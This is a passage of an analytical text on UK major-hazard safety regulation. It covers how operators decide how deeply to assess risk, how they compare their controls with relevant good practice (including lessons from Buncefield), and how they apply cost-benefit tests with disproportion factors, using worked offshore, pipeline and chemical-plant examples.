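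This process involves more calculation than the regulations require, since it assigns a frequency to every accident that is not screened out and uses cost-benefit analysis to assess further measures. The operator still has some choice over the level of detail, and can use a failure rate for a whole process unit, a piece of equipment, a sub-assembly or a single component. After calculating the totals, the operator checks whether each accident's contribution justifies a more detailed calculation. If the total risk is intolerable, the operator reconsiders both the level of detail and the controls.

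The working group also had to deal with a suggestion from some operators to divide the risk to the most exposed person by the number of shifts or teams, because any one person is on site for only part of the time. With five teams, this would reduce a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit for workers, to 1 in 5,000 without any change to the plant. Dividing the risk is reasonable only if the original figure assumed that one person was on site all the time. The group agreed an approach to the different ways of dividing a risk.

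### Offshore: from required QRA to evaluated risk

The first offshore regulations, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, required in their schedules that a safety case contain a demonstration based on the results of a quantitative risk assessment (QRA). They defined QRA as identifying hazards and evaluating their risk with calculations based on the frequency and magnitude of hazardous events. Spouge (1999), in a guide for the offshore industry, likewise described the British and Norwegian regulations as requiring QRA.

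Pape, then head of safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, wrote in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992) that Lord Cullen had been specific about QRA in only one place. Cullen wanted operators to use it to show that the "temporary safe refuge" would protect people while they gathered and decided whether to leave the platform. Most of those who died on Piper Alpha were in the accommodation block, where fumes asphyxiated them. HSE's initial benchmark was that a refuge should fail less than once in 1,000 years within its minimum endurance time, normally at least an hour.

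For everything else, HSE's draft guidance called for QRA wherever it was reasonably practicable, but HSE did not expect operators to calculate everything, even when the regulations named QRA. Pape accepted that a full QRA was laborious, could delay urgent decisions and produced imprecise figures. An operator might do better with a partial calculation, an unquantified analysis using the same tools, or tried and tested engineering standards.

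The explicit call for QRA appears to have gone by the time the 2005 regulations replaced those of 1992. Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* explains that an operator previously had to demonstrate that its major hazard risks were ALARP, whereas the new safety case had to show that the operator had identified and evaluated them. HSE wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens and move staff from assessing safety cases to inspection and verification, but the duty under the 1974 Act did not change.

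*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now cover the seas around Britain, and the 2005 regulations apply only to internal waters such as estuaries. Under the 2015 regulations, an operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken measures to control them so that it complies with the law. Under the European directive behind these regulations, the operator is expected to assess likelihood as well as consequences. It therefore cannot ignore likelihood, but this wording does not oblige it to calculate a frequency.

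### Decision contexts A, B and C

Offshore operators have their own method for choosing the type of analysis. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), a voluntary document from the industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, replaced a framework the industry had used since 1999. The guidance applies to individual decisions, such as whether to fit a particular valve, and not to a whole site. The operator first places the decision in one of three contexts.

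| | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Normal, well-understood business with clear good practice | New to the company or the area, infrequent, or lacking clear good practice | New and unproven, with no established practice for the whole activity |
| Risk and uncertainty | Risks well understood, minimal uncertainty | Some uncertainty, which established data and methods can handle | Significant uncertainty, unproven data or methods, experts disagree |
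| Interest from others | No interest from partners or significant interest from the media | Some interest from partners, possible objections and local coverage | Strong interest from partners, likely objections from pressure groups and adverse national coverage |
| Basis for the decision | Good practice | Good practice and engineering risk assessment | Good practice, engineering risk assessment and a precautionary approach |

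The contexts have no sharp boundaries, so a decision can fall between two of them. In every context, the operator must meet good practice and the risk must not be intolerable. Novelty, uncertainty or outside interest moves a decision towards C. Outside interest differs from the other two because a campaign against a pipeline, for example, does not make it more likely to leak. Oil & Gas UK reasons that the views of partners, regulators and the public will normally lead an operator to decide more rigorously or more conservatively. It acknowledges that an operator averse to severe accidents and the resulting damage to its reputation and finances may do more than ALARP requires.

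In context A, the operator can usually justify its decision by showing that it follows recognised codes. In context B it also needs engineering risk assessment, which covers anything from modelling a fire to a full QRA with cost-benefit analysis. The assessment doesn't always have to include frequencies. An operator that can build a facility to withstand the largest possible explosion doesn't need to know how often explosions will happen, but if building to that strength is impracticable, it has to assess the risk to find out how much protection is enough.

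Oil & Gas UK also wants the method to be sensitive enough to tell the options apart. A risk matrix, which sorts accidents into broad bands, suits everyday workplace risks. It is too coarse to justify leaving out a subsea isolation valve, which cuts off the gas or oil in a pipeline before it can feed a fire on the platform. A QRA can show what such a valve achieves, but it is little use for most workplace risks because the data are not accurate enough to distinguish one precaution from another. If two methods give different answers, the operator should re-examine the assumptions and data rather than average the results, and take a precautionary approach if significant uncertainty remains.

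In context C, the operator replaces uncertain analysis with conservative assumptions, which make it more likely to adopt a safety measure. It must consider at least the worst accident that could really happen, but not hypothetical hazards with no evidence behind them. HSE's policy, which Oil & Gas UK adopts, is to invoke the precautionary principle when evidence or a plausible causal explanation gives good reason to think that serious harm might occur, and the uncertainty is too great to evaluate that harm with confidence. The operator may then have to adopt measures whose cost seems grossly disproportionate to the benefit, because it cannot show with sufficient certainty that the risk would be ALARP without them.

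### A corroded caisson above a gas pipeline

One of Oil & Gas UK's worked examples concerns a gas platform that had been operating for about 20 years. A caisson, a large vertical pipe hanging from the platform into the sea, was corroding directly above the gas export pipeline. If the caisson broke off and ruptured the pipeline, gas would engulf the platform. The operator had no inspection data for the parts it was most concerned about, and it could not test whether the pipeline's isolation valve would close. The platform normally held 76 people, and the operator planned to bring a floating hotel alongside, raising the total to 300. Because the potential consequences were severe and nobody knew the caisson's condition, the operator put the decision in context C.

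It then estimated a lowest and a highest value for each uncertain input. Two of the platform's twelve caissons had already failed. The lowest failure rate, 1 in 120 a year, assumed that failures could have happened at any time in the 20 years. The highest, 1 in 18, assumed that ageing had made them possible only in the last three. It estimated the chance that a falling caisson would hit the pipeline at between 17% and 100%. If the valve failed, the chance that the gas would ignite was between 10% and 100%, and everybody on the platform would probably die. Multiplying the lowest values together gives a fatal fire about once in 7,000 years, and multiplying the highest gives one every 18 years.

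Oil & Gas UK concluded that the individual risk was highly likely to be intolerable, and the operator shut the platform down. The inputs leave some doubt about that conclusion, however. A worker who spent 40% of the year offshore already faced a risk of about 1 in 3,200 a year from other hazards. Adding the risk from the caisson with the valve failed gives a total of about 1 in 2,700 on the most favourable figures, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 44 on the least favourable. The calculation could not establish whether the risk was intolerable, but it showed that the operator could not rule out an extremely high risk. Under a precautionary approach, that was enough to justify stopping production.

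To restart, the operator had to inspect the caisson as far as practicable, fit a restraint to stop it falling, inspect both frequently, and plan to remove the caisson. The operator also had to assume that the valve did not work unless it could gain confidence otherwise. The assessment judged that the inspection and the restraint each had a 10% chance of failure and that these failures were independent, which cut the estimated risk by a factor of 100. Independence is the most important of these judgements, because the true reduction would be smaller if an unseen crack could defeat both the inspection and the restraint.

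### Choosing the depth before the risk is known

HSE's COMAH rule seems circular. The level of risk determines how deep the assessment must be, but the operator carries out the assessment to find the level of risk.

Regulators get round this by starting with facts that do not depend on a frequency, such as how much of a substance a site holds, how far a release would spread and how many people are within reach. Experts can then roughly judge how likely a release is. For explosives sites, HSE's *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports* recommends an initial assessment by a small group who know the operations and materials and have expertise in risk analysis. They use professional judgement to estimate likelihood and consequences, in defined words or, more probably, with approximate numbers of people affected. This estimate only has to be good enough to choose a method,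 which then produces a better one. The offshore framework depends less on the level of risk, since an operator can tell that a design is new, or that experts disagree about it, before calculating anything.

This makes the procedure iterative, which is a reasonable answer to the objection as long as later work can correct the first estimate. But later work tends to correct only estimates that are too high, because an operator with a low estimate stops at good practice and never does the close study that would reveal the error. The operator also makes the first estimate itself and saves money if it is low. An independent check helps, and HSE's screening tools gave its assessors one, but HSE has withdrawn the guidance that contained those tools.

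Starting with consequences does not help with an accident that nobody has listed. The platform with the corroded caisson had a QRA, which estimated the risk to the most exposed workers at 1 in 3,200 a year, within the tolerable region. But the QRA did not specifically cover caisson failure, and a more detailed calculation of the accidents it did include would not have exposed the gap.

The screening also depends partly on frequency. An assessor can tell from the largest possible death toll that an accident deserves attention, but still needs its frequency to place it in a region. HSE's companion policy acknowledged that frequency estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the tolerable region for societal risk covered only about a hundredfold range of frequencies. An accident estimated to be in the middle of the region might therefore belong at either edge, where HSE would have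 expected a very different depth of assessment.

The approaches also diverge when the possible harm is severe and there are no data on how often it happens. The COMAH rule called for more quantification as risk increased, while the offshore framework calls for more conservative assumptions as uncertainty increases. Under the COMAH rule, a new process that could kill hundreds would need a QRA, but the operator would have to guess the frequencies, so it would be a QRA in form only. In its companion policy, HSE leaned towards precaution, expecting operators to adopt measures that looked reasonable on their face where the uncertainty was large or the worst accident would create a significant societal risk. This rule is more useful because an operator can follow it without knowing how often the accident happens.

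The framework still depends on someone being able to describe the worst accident. For a storage tank, the quantity inside limits the harm, and engineers can model how far it would spread. For an activity with no such physical limit, almost any decision might belong in context C, and the context would no longer help the operator decide where to focus its effort. The operator would have to rely on Oil & Gas UK's distinction between an accident that could happen and a hypothetical one with no evidence behind it. Experts who disagree about the risk may well disagree about which kind of accident they are facing, and the framework has no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

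## Comparing the controls with relevant good practice

A dutyholder begins the demonstration by comparing its controls with relevant good practice, whatever depth of assessment it chooses. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, defines good practice as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a dutyholder applies them appropriately to a relevant case. A practice can be a physical control, such as a relief valve, or an administrative one, such as a testing schedule. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025), a guide for nuclear inspectors, also counts methods of analysis, design principles and risk targets as good practice.

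### Why the comparison settles most cases

HSE can often rely on this comparison because there are usually only a few ways to deal with a hazard, and in many cases somebody has already worked out which is best. The people who set the practice considered how much risk individuals would face, whether the controls were technically feasible, what they would cost and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A workshop that guards its saws in the accepted way therefore doesn't need to estimate how often an unguarded saw would injure someone. It still has the legal duty, however, and is responsible for the result if the practice did not suit its circumstances.

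A comparison with good practice contains no probability because it relies on the people who set the practice having already weighed its costs and benefits for a typical site. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how closely the dutyholder's site resembles the sites they had in mind. Their weighing may itself have been a matter of judgement, since HSE expects them to take account of costs and benefits but does not insist that they calculate them.

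HSE may accept that following good practice is enough to control all or part of a risk, and it does not normally accept a lower standard of protection. Where an accident could have severe consequences, it gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. The operator of a large chlorine store would therefore gain little by calculating that a missing control would rarely be needed.

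"Best" practice differs from "good" practice in that it usually goes beyond the legal minimum. ONR tells its inspectors that they should not normally consider best practice. HSE makes more use of it, suggesting that designers of new plant compare their work with the levels of safety achieved by "best practice" designs. This comparison can show designers what is technically possible, but an inspector who treated best practice as the standard would be asking for more than the law requires.

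### The sources and their legal weight

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court.

| Source | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Approved codes of practice | Codes that a regulator has approved under the 1974 Act | Special status under section 17 of the Act |
| Regulators' published guidance | HSE guidance, ONR's guides for inspectors | Likely to persuade a court, but not binding |
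| Other written sources | British and international standards, guidance from government departments, trade bodies and professional institutions | Regulators may recognise it as good practice |
| Unwritten practice | The well-established habits of an industry | Regulators may recognise it if it passes the same tests |

If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant part of an approved code, the court will find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. According to HSE, a company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. This does not apply to hazards that the code leaves out.

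Section 40 already requires a company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An approved code makes this harder to prove by identifying a specific measure that the regulator considers reasonable. The company must then explain why it did not take that measure, instead of defending its precautions in general terms.

The other sources have no special legal status. ONR describes relevant good practice as a regulatory policy concept with no basis in legislation. A dutyholder may therefore choose a different approach, but ONR may ask for evidence that it reduces the risk by as much as the accepted one. HSE also expects assurance that it does.

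A dutyholder can sometimes provide that evidence without knowing the probability of an accident. Suppose a factory replaces a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn, and leaves out the fire protection that the usual guidance recommends for the flammable fluid. Without estimating how often fires happen, it can argue that it has removed their cause. The comparison is much harder if the new approach prevents some accidents but makes others more likely, because the dutyholder then has to know roughly how common each kind is.

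ONR also discourages dutyholders from combining parts of several standards when one authoritative standard covers the whole subject, although it accepts that a combination may sometimes be justified. A company could otherwise take the least demanding requirement from each. Every control would then come from a respectable standard, but together the controls might protect people less well than any one of the standards would.

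### Testing whether a practice fits

Before relying on a practice, the dutyholder has to establish that it was properly formulated, applies to the dutyholder's circumstances, is up to date, and covers all the risks.

HSE will recognise a practice only if it takes account, where relevant, of individual and societal risk, costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible. As far as possible, the practice should eliminate hazards or control them at source with physical engineering, and minimise reliance on procedures and protective equipment, which work only if people use them correctly. HSE also expects a clear definition of the circumstances in which the practice applies.

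That definition helps the dutyholder judge whether a practice is relevant. A standard for tanks at atmospheric pressure may be a poor guide to pressurised ones, even when they hold the same liquid. HSE warns that high-hazard sites may need further measures when their circumstances fall partly outside the scope of a practice. Good practice helps least with new technology, which may have no established practice.

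A practice can go out of date when new equipment gives better control, a control becomes cheaper, or people learn more about the hazard or become less willing to tolerate it. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)*, for example, was written for assessors when the COMAH regime began. In June 2007 HSE added a warning that the guidance had not been updated since, that some of the standards it referred to would have changed, and that it might no longer reflect what the industry and regulators knew. HSE told readers to use it only as an aide-mémoire.

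Even authoritative nuclear guidance changes. ONR counts its Safety Assessment Principles as relevant good practice. Its rewrite of the current 2014 edition is meant to reflect current law, international standards and the latest technology and industry practice, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). An operator that has just compared its plant with the 2014 edition will need to check what the new edition changes.

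For a large site, the hardest test is often whether good practice covers all the risks. HSE notes that a document may deal with only some of the risks a dutyholder must consider, and that there may be no practice that covers them all. It thinks this is particularly likely for major investments in safety and for sites that need a safety case. A site may also have a suitable code for each hazard but none that covers how one accident could set off another.

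HSE warns dutyholders not to assume that a universal practice is good practice or reduces risk to ALARP. Companies buy similar equipment, copy one another and compete on price, so a practice can spread without anyone weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it. If common use were enough, an industry could lower its own legal standard by collectively neglecting a hazard.

### Making the comparison and dealing with gaps

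The dutyholder lists the hazards and how each could cause an accident, then matches each one to a control and the source that recommends it. The table shows part of such a comparison for an imaginary solvent depot.

| Hazard | Control on site | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfilling a tank during a delivery | Level gauge and separate high-level alarm | Trade association guidance | Controls match, and test records show that both work |
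| Spill from a leaking tank | Containment wall, smaller than the guidance now recommends | HSE guidance | Gap: the operator will raise the wall |
| Static spark during pumping | Earthed pipes and road tankers | International standard | Controls match, but drivers sometimes skip the earthing, so the operator will fit an interlock that stops the pump |
| Fire spreading from a neighbouring warehouse | None | No source found | The operator must work out what measures to take |

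The entry for static sparks would look satisfactory if the operator compared only its written procedures with the standard. A useful comparison needs evidence that the controls work and that people use them. It must also start from a complete list of hazards, because a hazard missing from the first column will not show up as a gap. The QRA for the platform with the corroded caisson had the same problem.

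An operator that finds a gap can close it or show that another control provides at least the same protection. At an existing plant, the operator may also be able to show that meeting the full modern standard is not reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that fitting a control to an old plant can cost more than designing it into a new one, that the installation work may be dangerous, and that the plant may soon close. But the operator still has to look for a partial or alternative measure. The solvent depot, for example, might be unable to raise its wall without undermining the tanks, but could store less solvent in them.

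ONR expects operators to compare old nuclear facilities with modern practice, even where the standards were written after the facility was built. It may accept an argument based on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, and the risk meanwhile stays below the intolerable level. This stops an operator from avoiding an improvement by predicting a closure that it later postpones. ONR also says operators should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably at least as good. That advice is hard to reconcile with ONR's acceptance that modernising an old facility is sometimes not reasonably practicable, since any partial measure the operator can still take will often be worse than the modern standard. In such cases the operator would do better to rely on a reasoned argument about the particular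 facility than on a calculation.

For a new plant, HSE treats current good practice as the starting point and expects the designer to consider further options. Where good practice does not fully cover a high-hazard situation, HSE also expects the dutyholder to comply with it and then consider what else would reduce the risk. HSE may choose not to press for further measures where the risk is already broadly acceptable and the improvement would be small, but the legal duty still applies.

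### Reusing accepted designs in the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry has complained that it often has to justify the same solution repeatedly. In response to this and other complaints, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) worked with regulators and companies on a set of principles, *Ways of Working* (2025). Under these principles, where there is definitive good practice for a hazard and regulators have accepted it elsewhere, everyone involved should consider accepting it as a demonstration without new studies. The practice may come from another industry or country. It may also be a whole design, such as a replicated activity, piece of equipment or facility.

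DESNZ says the practice must be relevant to the new circumstances. It also wants regulators and companies to keep to earlier decisions wherever possible, unless requirements, technology or operating experience have changed. The principles create no new legal requirements, and good practice is only a starting point for novel or high-risk situations.

ONR had already adopted a similar position on building several reactors to one design. If the overall nuclear risk is low and the timescale is reasonable, a dutyholder that makes a suitable case can use a completed plant as the template for the next one, generally without reopening arguments that ONR has already accepted. The dutyholder must still account for differences between locations and anything learned from building and running the earlier plant.

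Replication saves effort, and operators of identical plants can learn from one another's faults. But it also copies any mistake in the original argument. If the designers of the first reactor overlooked a hazard, every later reactor will have the same weakness, and people will be less likely to look for the weakness because ONR accepted the first reactor. The requirement to learn from experience helps only after the fault has appeared somewhere.

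ONR has also tried to correct misunderstandings about good practice. ONR's *Exploring Relevant Good Practice in the nuclear industry* (2025) describes a workshop in Manchester where it and the other nuclear regulators explained their positions to industry. A member of the Fingleton taskforce attended. In February 2026, ONR announced a new policy team to review key documents and run further workshops for inspectors and companies (*Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, 2026).

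On 30 September 2026 ONR announced a policy called "Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement". According to the announcement, reproduced beneath Wangmo's article, the policy explains how inspectors can use established controls and standards to assess whether a dutyholder is meeting its goal-setting duties. It stresses that good practice is a regulatory concept and not something the law prescribes. Possible sources of good practice range from approved codes to international practice and other industries.

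ONR says the policy is a clarification that does not lower standards. The announcement is consistent with this, since ONR's 2025 guide already made most of the same points. The policy could still change how inspectors behave. An inspector who treats guidance as a rule will reject a sound alternative to accepted practice because it is different, and a company that expects this will not propose one. But the company still has to show that its alternative is as good, so following accepted practice will often remain easier.

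### Buncefield and the rewriting of fuel storage practice

The Buncefield oil depot, near Hemel Hempstead, had controls that looked adequate for storing petrol. Staff monitored the level in each tank on a gauge. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow if the gauge or the staff failed, and bunds (walls around the tanks) should have contained any spill. HSE's guidance on storing flammable liquids in tanks dated from 1998. The industry and its regulators generally treated a burning pool of fuel as the worst credible accident at such a depot, and did not expect petrol vapour to explode violently in the open air.

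In the early hours of 11 December 2005, the gauge on one tank stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank, so the alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. The separate switch did not work either, because its installers and operators had not understood that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour exploded just after six o'clock. The explosion injured 43 people and started a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, largely because the surrounding offices were almost empty early on a Sunday. The bunds leaked, and fuel and firefighting water polluted the groundwater.

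Some of this was a failure to keep up existing practice. Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the operator did not need a new standard to know that it should be reliable. A comparison on paper would still have shown a gauge, an independent switch and a bund, each matching an accepted control. The practice itself was also inadequate, because a depot that followed it perfectly would have prepared for a pool fire but not for an explosion.

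The regulators warned operators of similar depots in February 2006. That year they also set up a joint task group with the industry, which published its final report in July 2007. Its successor, the Process Safety Leadership Group, published fuller standards in December 2009, four years after the explosion. These applied to above-ground petrol tanks with walls more than 5 metres high, filled at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. They called for reliable overfill protection independent of the gauge, and covered bunds, maintenance and the management of fuel deliveries. HSE did not publish a new edition of its own 1998 guidance until 2015.

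Critics object that good practice lags behind accidents, and Buncefield supports them more strongly than the four-year delay suggests. Petrol had already overflowed from storage tanks and exploded at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985, so British practice was about twenty years behind accidents abroad when Buncefield happened.

HSE expects both regulators and dutyholders to keep good practice under review. Review worked reasonably well after the Buncefield explosion. Operators received a warning within months, and the detailed standards took longer partly because the regulators wrote them with the companies that would have to apply them. Before Buncefield, however, review had not led British operators to prepare for that kind of explosion, although similar ones had happened at Newark and Naples. Review works only if somebody looks for evidence that the practice is wrong, and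 an operator whose site follows the guidance has little reason to look.

An operator can reduce this weakness by studying accidents and near misses at similar sites, including those abroad, and by asking what would happen if each accepted control failed. At Buncefield, that question might have led someone to test whether the switch would stop the flow. These steps do not remove the weakness, because some hazards have no precedent to study. A delay of several years may be tolerable where the first accident injures people and prompts a better standard, but where it could kill hundreds, the operator has to look for further measures itself instead of waiting for accepted practice to improve.

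## Judging further measures when the risk has no number

An operator whose controls meet good practice must still look for further ways to reduce the risk. In its COMAH guidance for assessors, HSE expected the operator to answer two questions about each major accident: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? HSE has withdrawn that guidance, but ONR still puts nearly the same questions to nuclear operators and calls the test behind them "primarily a qualitative one".

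Answering the first question doesn't require a probability, because an engineer can list a second shut-off valve as a possible measure without knowing how often the first one sticks. The second question is harder, because an operator that rejects the valve as too expensive is comparing its price with a benefit that depends on how often the valve would be needed.

### Listing what more could be done

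HSE wanted a systematic list of measures. It thought that in most cases operators could do more without shutting the plant down, so an operator that submits an empty list has probably not looked very hard.

The usual way to list further measures is to work down a hierarchy of controls. ONR's version, taken partly from the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and reducing it above controlling it or limiting the harm. Among controls, it ranks engineered protection above procedures, and measures that protect everybody above measures that protect one person at a time.

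Suppose a factory burns liquefied petroleum gas to heat its process. The storage vessel is close to an office where ten people work, and leaking gas could explode.

| Level | Possible measure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Heat the process with electricity and remove the vessel | Nothing, once the gas has gone |
| Reduce the hazard | Fit a smaller vessel | More frequent deliveries, each of which could leak |
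| Control it with equipment | Fit gas detectors that close the valves automatically | Detectors and valves that work on the day |
| Protect everyone in the office | Move the office away from the vessel | Staff not drifting back to the old building |
| Control it with procedures | Require a permit for welding near the vessel | Somebody checking before signing |
| Protect individuals | Issue flame-resistant clothing | People wearing it, and a fire rather than an explosion |

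ONR expects operators to begin with the safest option, which means they have to justify settling for less rather than justify each extra measure. ONR also wants the list to include partial measures, combinations, and quick measures to protect people while slower ones are under way. For example, the works could fit gas detectors this month and move the office next year.

HSE accepts in its guidelines for inspectors that a hazard cannot always be eliminated. It could not reject a hazardous design if the core of the business were impossible without it, though it expects such cases to be rare. A company that sells bottled gas can use this argument, but a factory that uses gas only for heat cannot, because it could get heat another way.

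No method guarantees a complete list of further measures. Under HSE's companion policy for major hazards, the risk counted as ALARP if neither HSE's inspectors nor the operator could identify a further measure that looked reasonable. The result depended on how hard both sides had looked, so HSE commissioned one database of risk-reduction measures for its assessors and another of what the measures cost. It also told inspectors to discuss the options with the operator face to face wherever the societal risk was appreciable. A database helps much less with a type of plant that nobody has built than with one that many companies already run.

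### The presumption in favour of a measure

On the second question, HSE required operators to adopt any measure that was "prima facie reasonable" (reasonable on its face) on engineering grounds, unless they could show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Engineers first judge whether the measure would work on this plant, whether it acts on the accident in question, and whether it introduces something worse. They can usually judge this without a failure rate. If the measure passes, the operator installs it by default, even when nobody knows how likely an accident is, because the operator bears the legal burden of proof.

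Engineers can always think of another safety measure. For broadly acceptable risks, HSE required an operator that followed good practice to consider only further measures that were obvious and cheap. But for a severe hazard of unknown frequency, only the cost of each measure limits what the rule requires, so it matters a good deal which costs the operator may count.

When several measures pass the test, the operator must take the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk. HSE says the law does not let it accept a less protective option because that option is significantly cheaper. If moving the office and building a blast wall were both reasonably practicable, and the move left less risk, the works could not choose the wall to save money. At an existing plant, the operator compares each option with the present situation. At a new plant, it starts from a design known to be reasonably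 practicable, such as existing good practice, because it cannot separate the cost of safety from the cost of building.

### What counts as sacrifice

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a guide for inspectors that still uses 2003 values, lists what belongs under Asquith's "money, time or trouble". An operator may count the cost of installation, operation, training and extra maintenance. It may also count output lost if it shuts the plant only to fit the measure, and any lasting loss of output, such as when a guard slows a machine.

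HSE disallows the cost of anything beyond what the measure needs, which it calls gold plating. It looks closely at lost production because that can easily be the largest cost. An offshore operator that stops for a month can still produce the oil later, so it can count little more than the interest on the delayed income and any extra operating costs. If lost production is what rules a measure out, the operator must show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change that. Suppose the works estimates that moving its office would cost £700,000, including £200,000 for a week's shutdown. If it shuts down every summer anyway, it could move the office then, and the cost would be £500,000.

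HSE does not consider the project's financial viability or the firm's ability to pay when judging whether a measure is reasonably practicable, so that dutyholders compete on equal terms. ONR applies the same rule, except that difficulty in prioritising work, or in having the means to carry it out, can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". A site with only one qualified team could use this to argue about which of two measures should come first, but it would be a poor reason for doing neither.

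Costs that fall on other people are also excluded. In ONR's example of two neighbouring nuclear sites, the first cannot reject a measure because of what it would cost the second.

If a measure would also prevent damage to the plant, HSE wants the operator to subtract the expected saving from the measure's cost, not add it to the safety benefit. The test multiplies benefits by the proportion factor, so with a factor of 10, an expected saving of £100,000 would justify spending another £1 million if it were counted as a safety benefit, but only another £100,000 if it were subtracted from the cost. HSE makes an exception for plants that exist for safety, such as those that treat hazardous waste, where the cost of reinstating the plant may count as a benefit.

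### Moving risk from one group to another

A measure can protect one group by exposing another. HSE's treatment depends on whether the hazard is the same.

When a measure reduces one risk from a hazard but adds another from the same hazard, the operator subtracts the added risk from the benefit. Extractor fans protect workers by blowing fumes outside, where the public may breathe them in, so the fans' overall benefit is smaller than the benefit to workers. Replacing a bulk tank with drums reduces the risk to neighbours but increases it for the workers who change the drums. HSE counts such added risks only as far as the operator controls them. An operator who replaces a gas vessel with a smaller one would have to allow for leaks during the extra deliveries.

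If a measure creates a different hazard from the one it controls, the operator treats controlling the new hazard as a separate duty. HSE's example is a scaffold fan, a projecting platform that catches falling objects before they hit people below. Scaffolders could fall while putting it up. The operator should fit the fan and also reduce the scaffolders' risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If their risk would still be greater than the one the fan prevents, the operator should not fit the fan.

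These comparisons can work without probabilities when both risks are of the same kind. With the fumes, the operator can compare concentrations and the numbers of people breathing them. The comparison is much less reliable when one risk is familiar and the other has never happened. Moving the office to avoid an explosion exposes builders to ordinary construction accidents. There are good records of those accidents, but the works may have no records of explosions. An operator could reject almost any protection against a rare disaster by counting the minor accidents involved in installing it. To reject it fairly, the operator would have to say roughly how rare the disaster is.

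HSE also told its inspectors to consider the risks to workers and to the public separately, so an operator cannot use a large improvement for its staff to excuse neglecting a risk to its neighbours.

### The proportion factor and its origin

The proportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit that HSE does not consider grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, an operator must spend up to £3 million to obtain £1 million of benefit. HSE sets the minimum at 1, because a lower factor would be biased against safety, and expects the factor to rise with the risk. HSE has no formula for this increase and wants operators to argue for a factor given all the circumstances.

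The familiar disproportion factors come from the Sizewell B inquiry. According to ONR, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher public risks. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis describe these as rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear division took them as a starting point, and its major-hazards division used them in a similar form.

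Later guidance has repeated the figures without making them firmer. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), repeats them for the pipeline industry and also describes the Irish energy regulator's rule.

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| HSE, evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry | Up to 3 for workers, 2 for low public risks, 10 for high public risks |
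| HSE, policy on major hazards | At least 1, possibly 2, for the lowest tolerable risks, and at least 10 at the intolerable boundary |
| HSE, COMAH guidance (withdrawn) | At least 1, with 10 suggested as an upper value |
| HSE, checklist | Upwards of 1, with more than 10 unlikely in its chemical-plant example |
| UKOPA, pipelines | 10, unless the company already has its own value |
| Irish energy regulator | At least 2, with a robust justification for anything below 10 |

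HSE has thus treated 10 as a ceiling in one document and as a floor for the highest tolerable risks in another. It commissioned research on the question in 2008/9, and its COMAH guidance still described it as unclear how the factor changes with risk. No court has endorsed the number. One argument for 10 is that it matches the tenfold error HSE accepts in estimates of accident frequency, so an operator that underestimates the frequency tenfold and applies a factor of 10 will still spend about as much as the true benefit justifies.

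UKOPA's worked examples, which use fictional figures, show how to apply the factor. A rural pipeline poses a risk that calls for further measures. Laying concrete slabs over 300 metres of it would cost £375,000, or £9,375 a year over 40 years, and would reduce the expected number of casualties by 0.00037 a year. That is about £25 million for each casualty prevented, 10.1 times the £2.5 million at which UKOPA values preventing a death. Relaying the pipe with thicker walls would cost £1 million, and the same ratio would be 24.9. UKOPA rejects the thicker pipe as grossly disproportionate and treats the slabs as borderline, advising the operator to check that its assumptions are conservative.

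HSE's checklist supports a stricter reading. The inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and HSE does not find a rejection compelling if the ratio exceeds the limit by a smaller factor, unless the operator has already used the extreme values. The thicker pipe's ratio exceeds a limit of 10 by a factor of only 2.5, so if its inputs are uncertain, the case for rejecting it is not compelling either.

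### HSE's chemical-plant example

In the checklist's worked example of the ordinary calculation, a plant could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

| Harm | Number of people | Value of preventing each case | Benefit over 25 years |
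|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

Each benefit is the number of people multiplied by the value, by 1 in 100,000, and by 25. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

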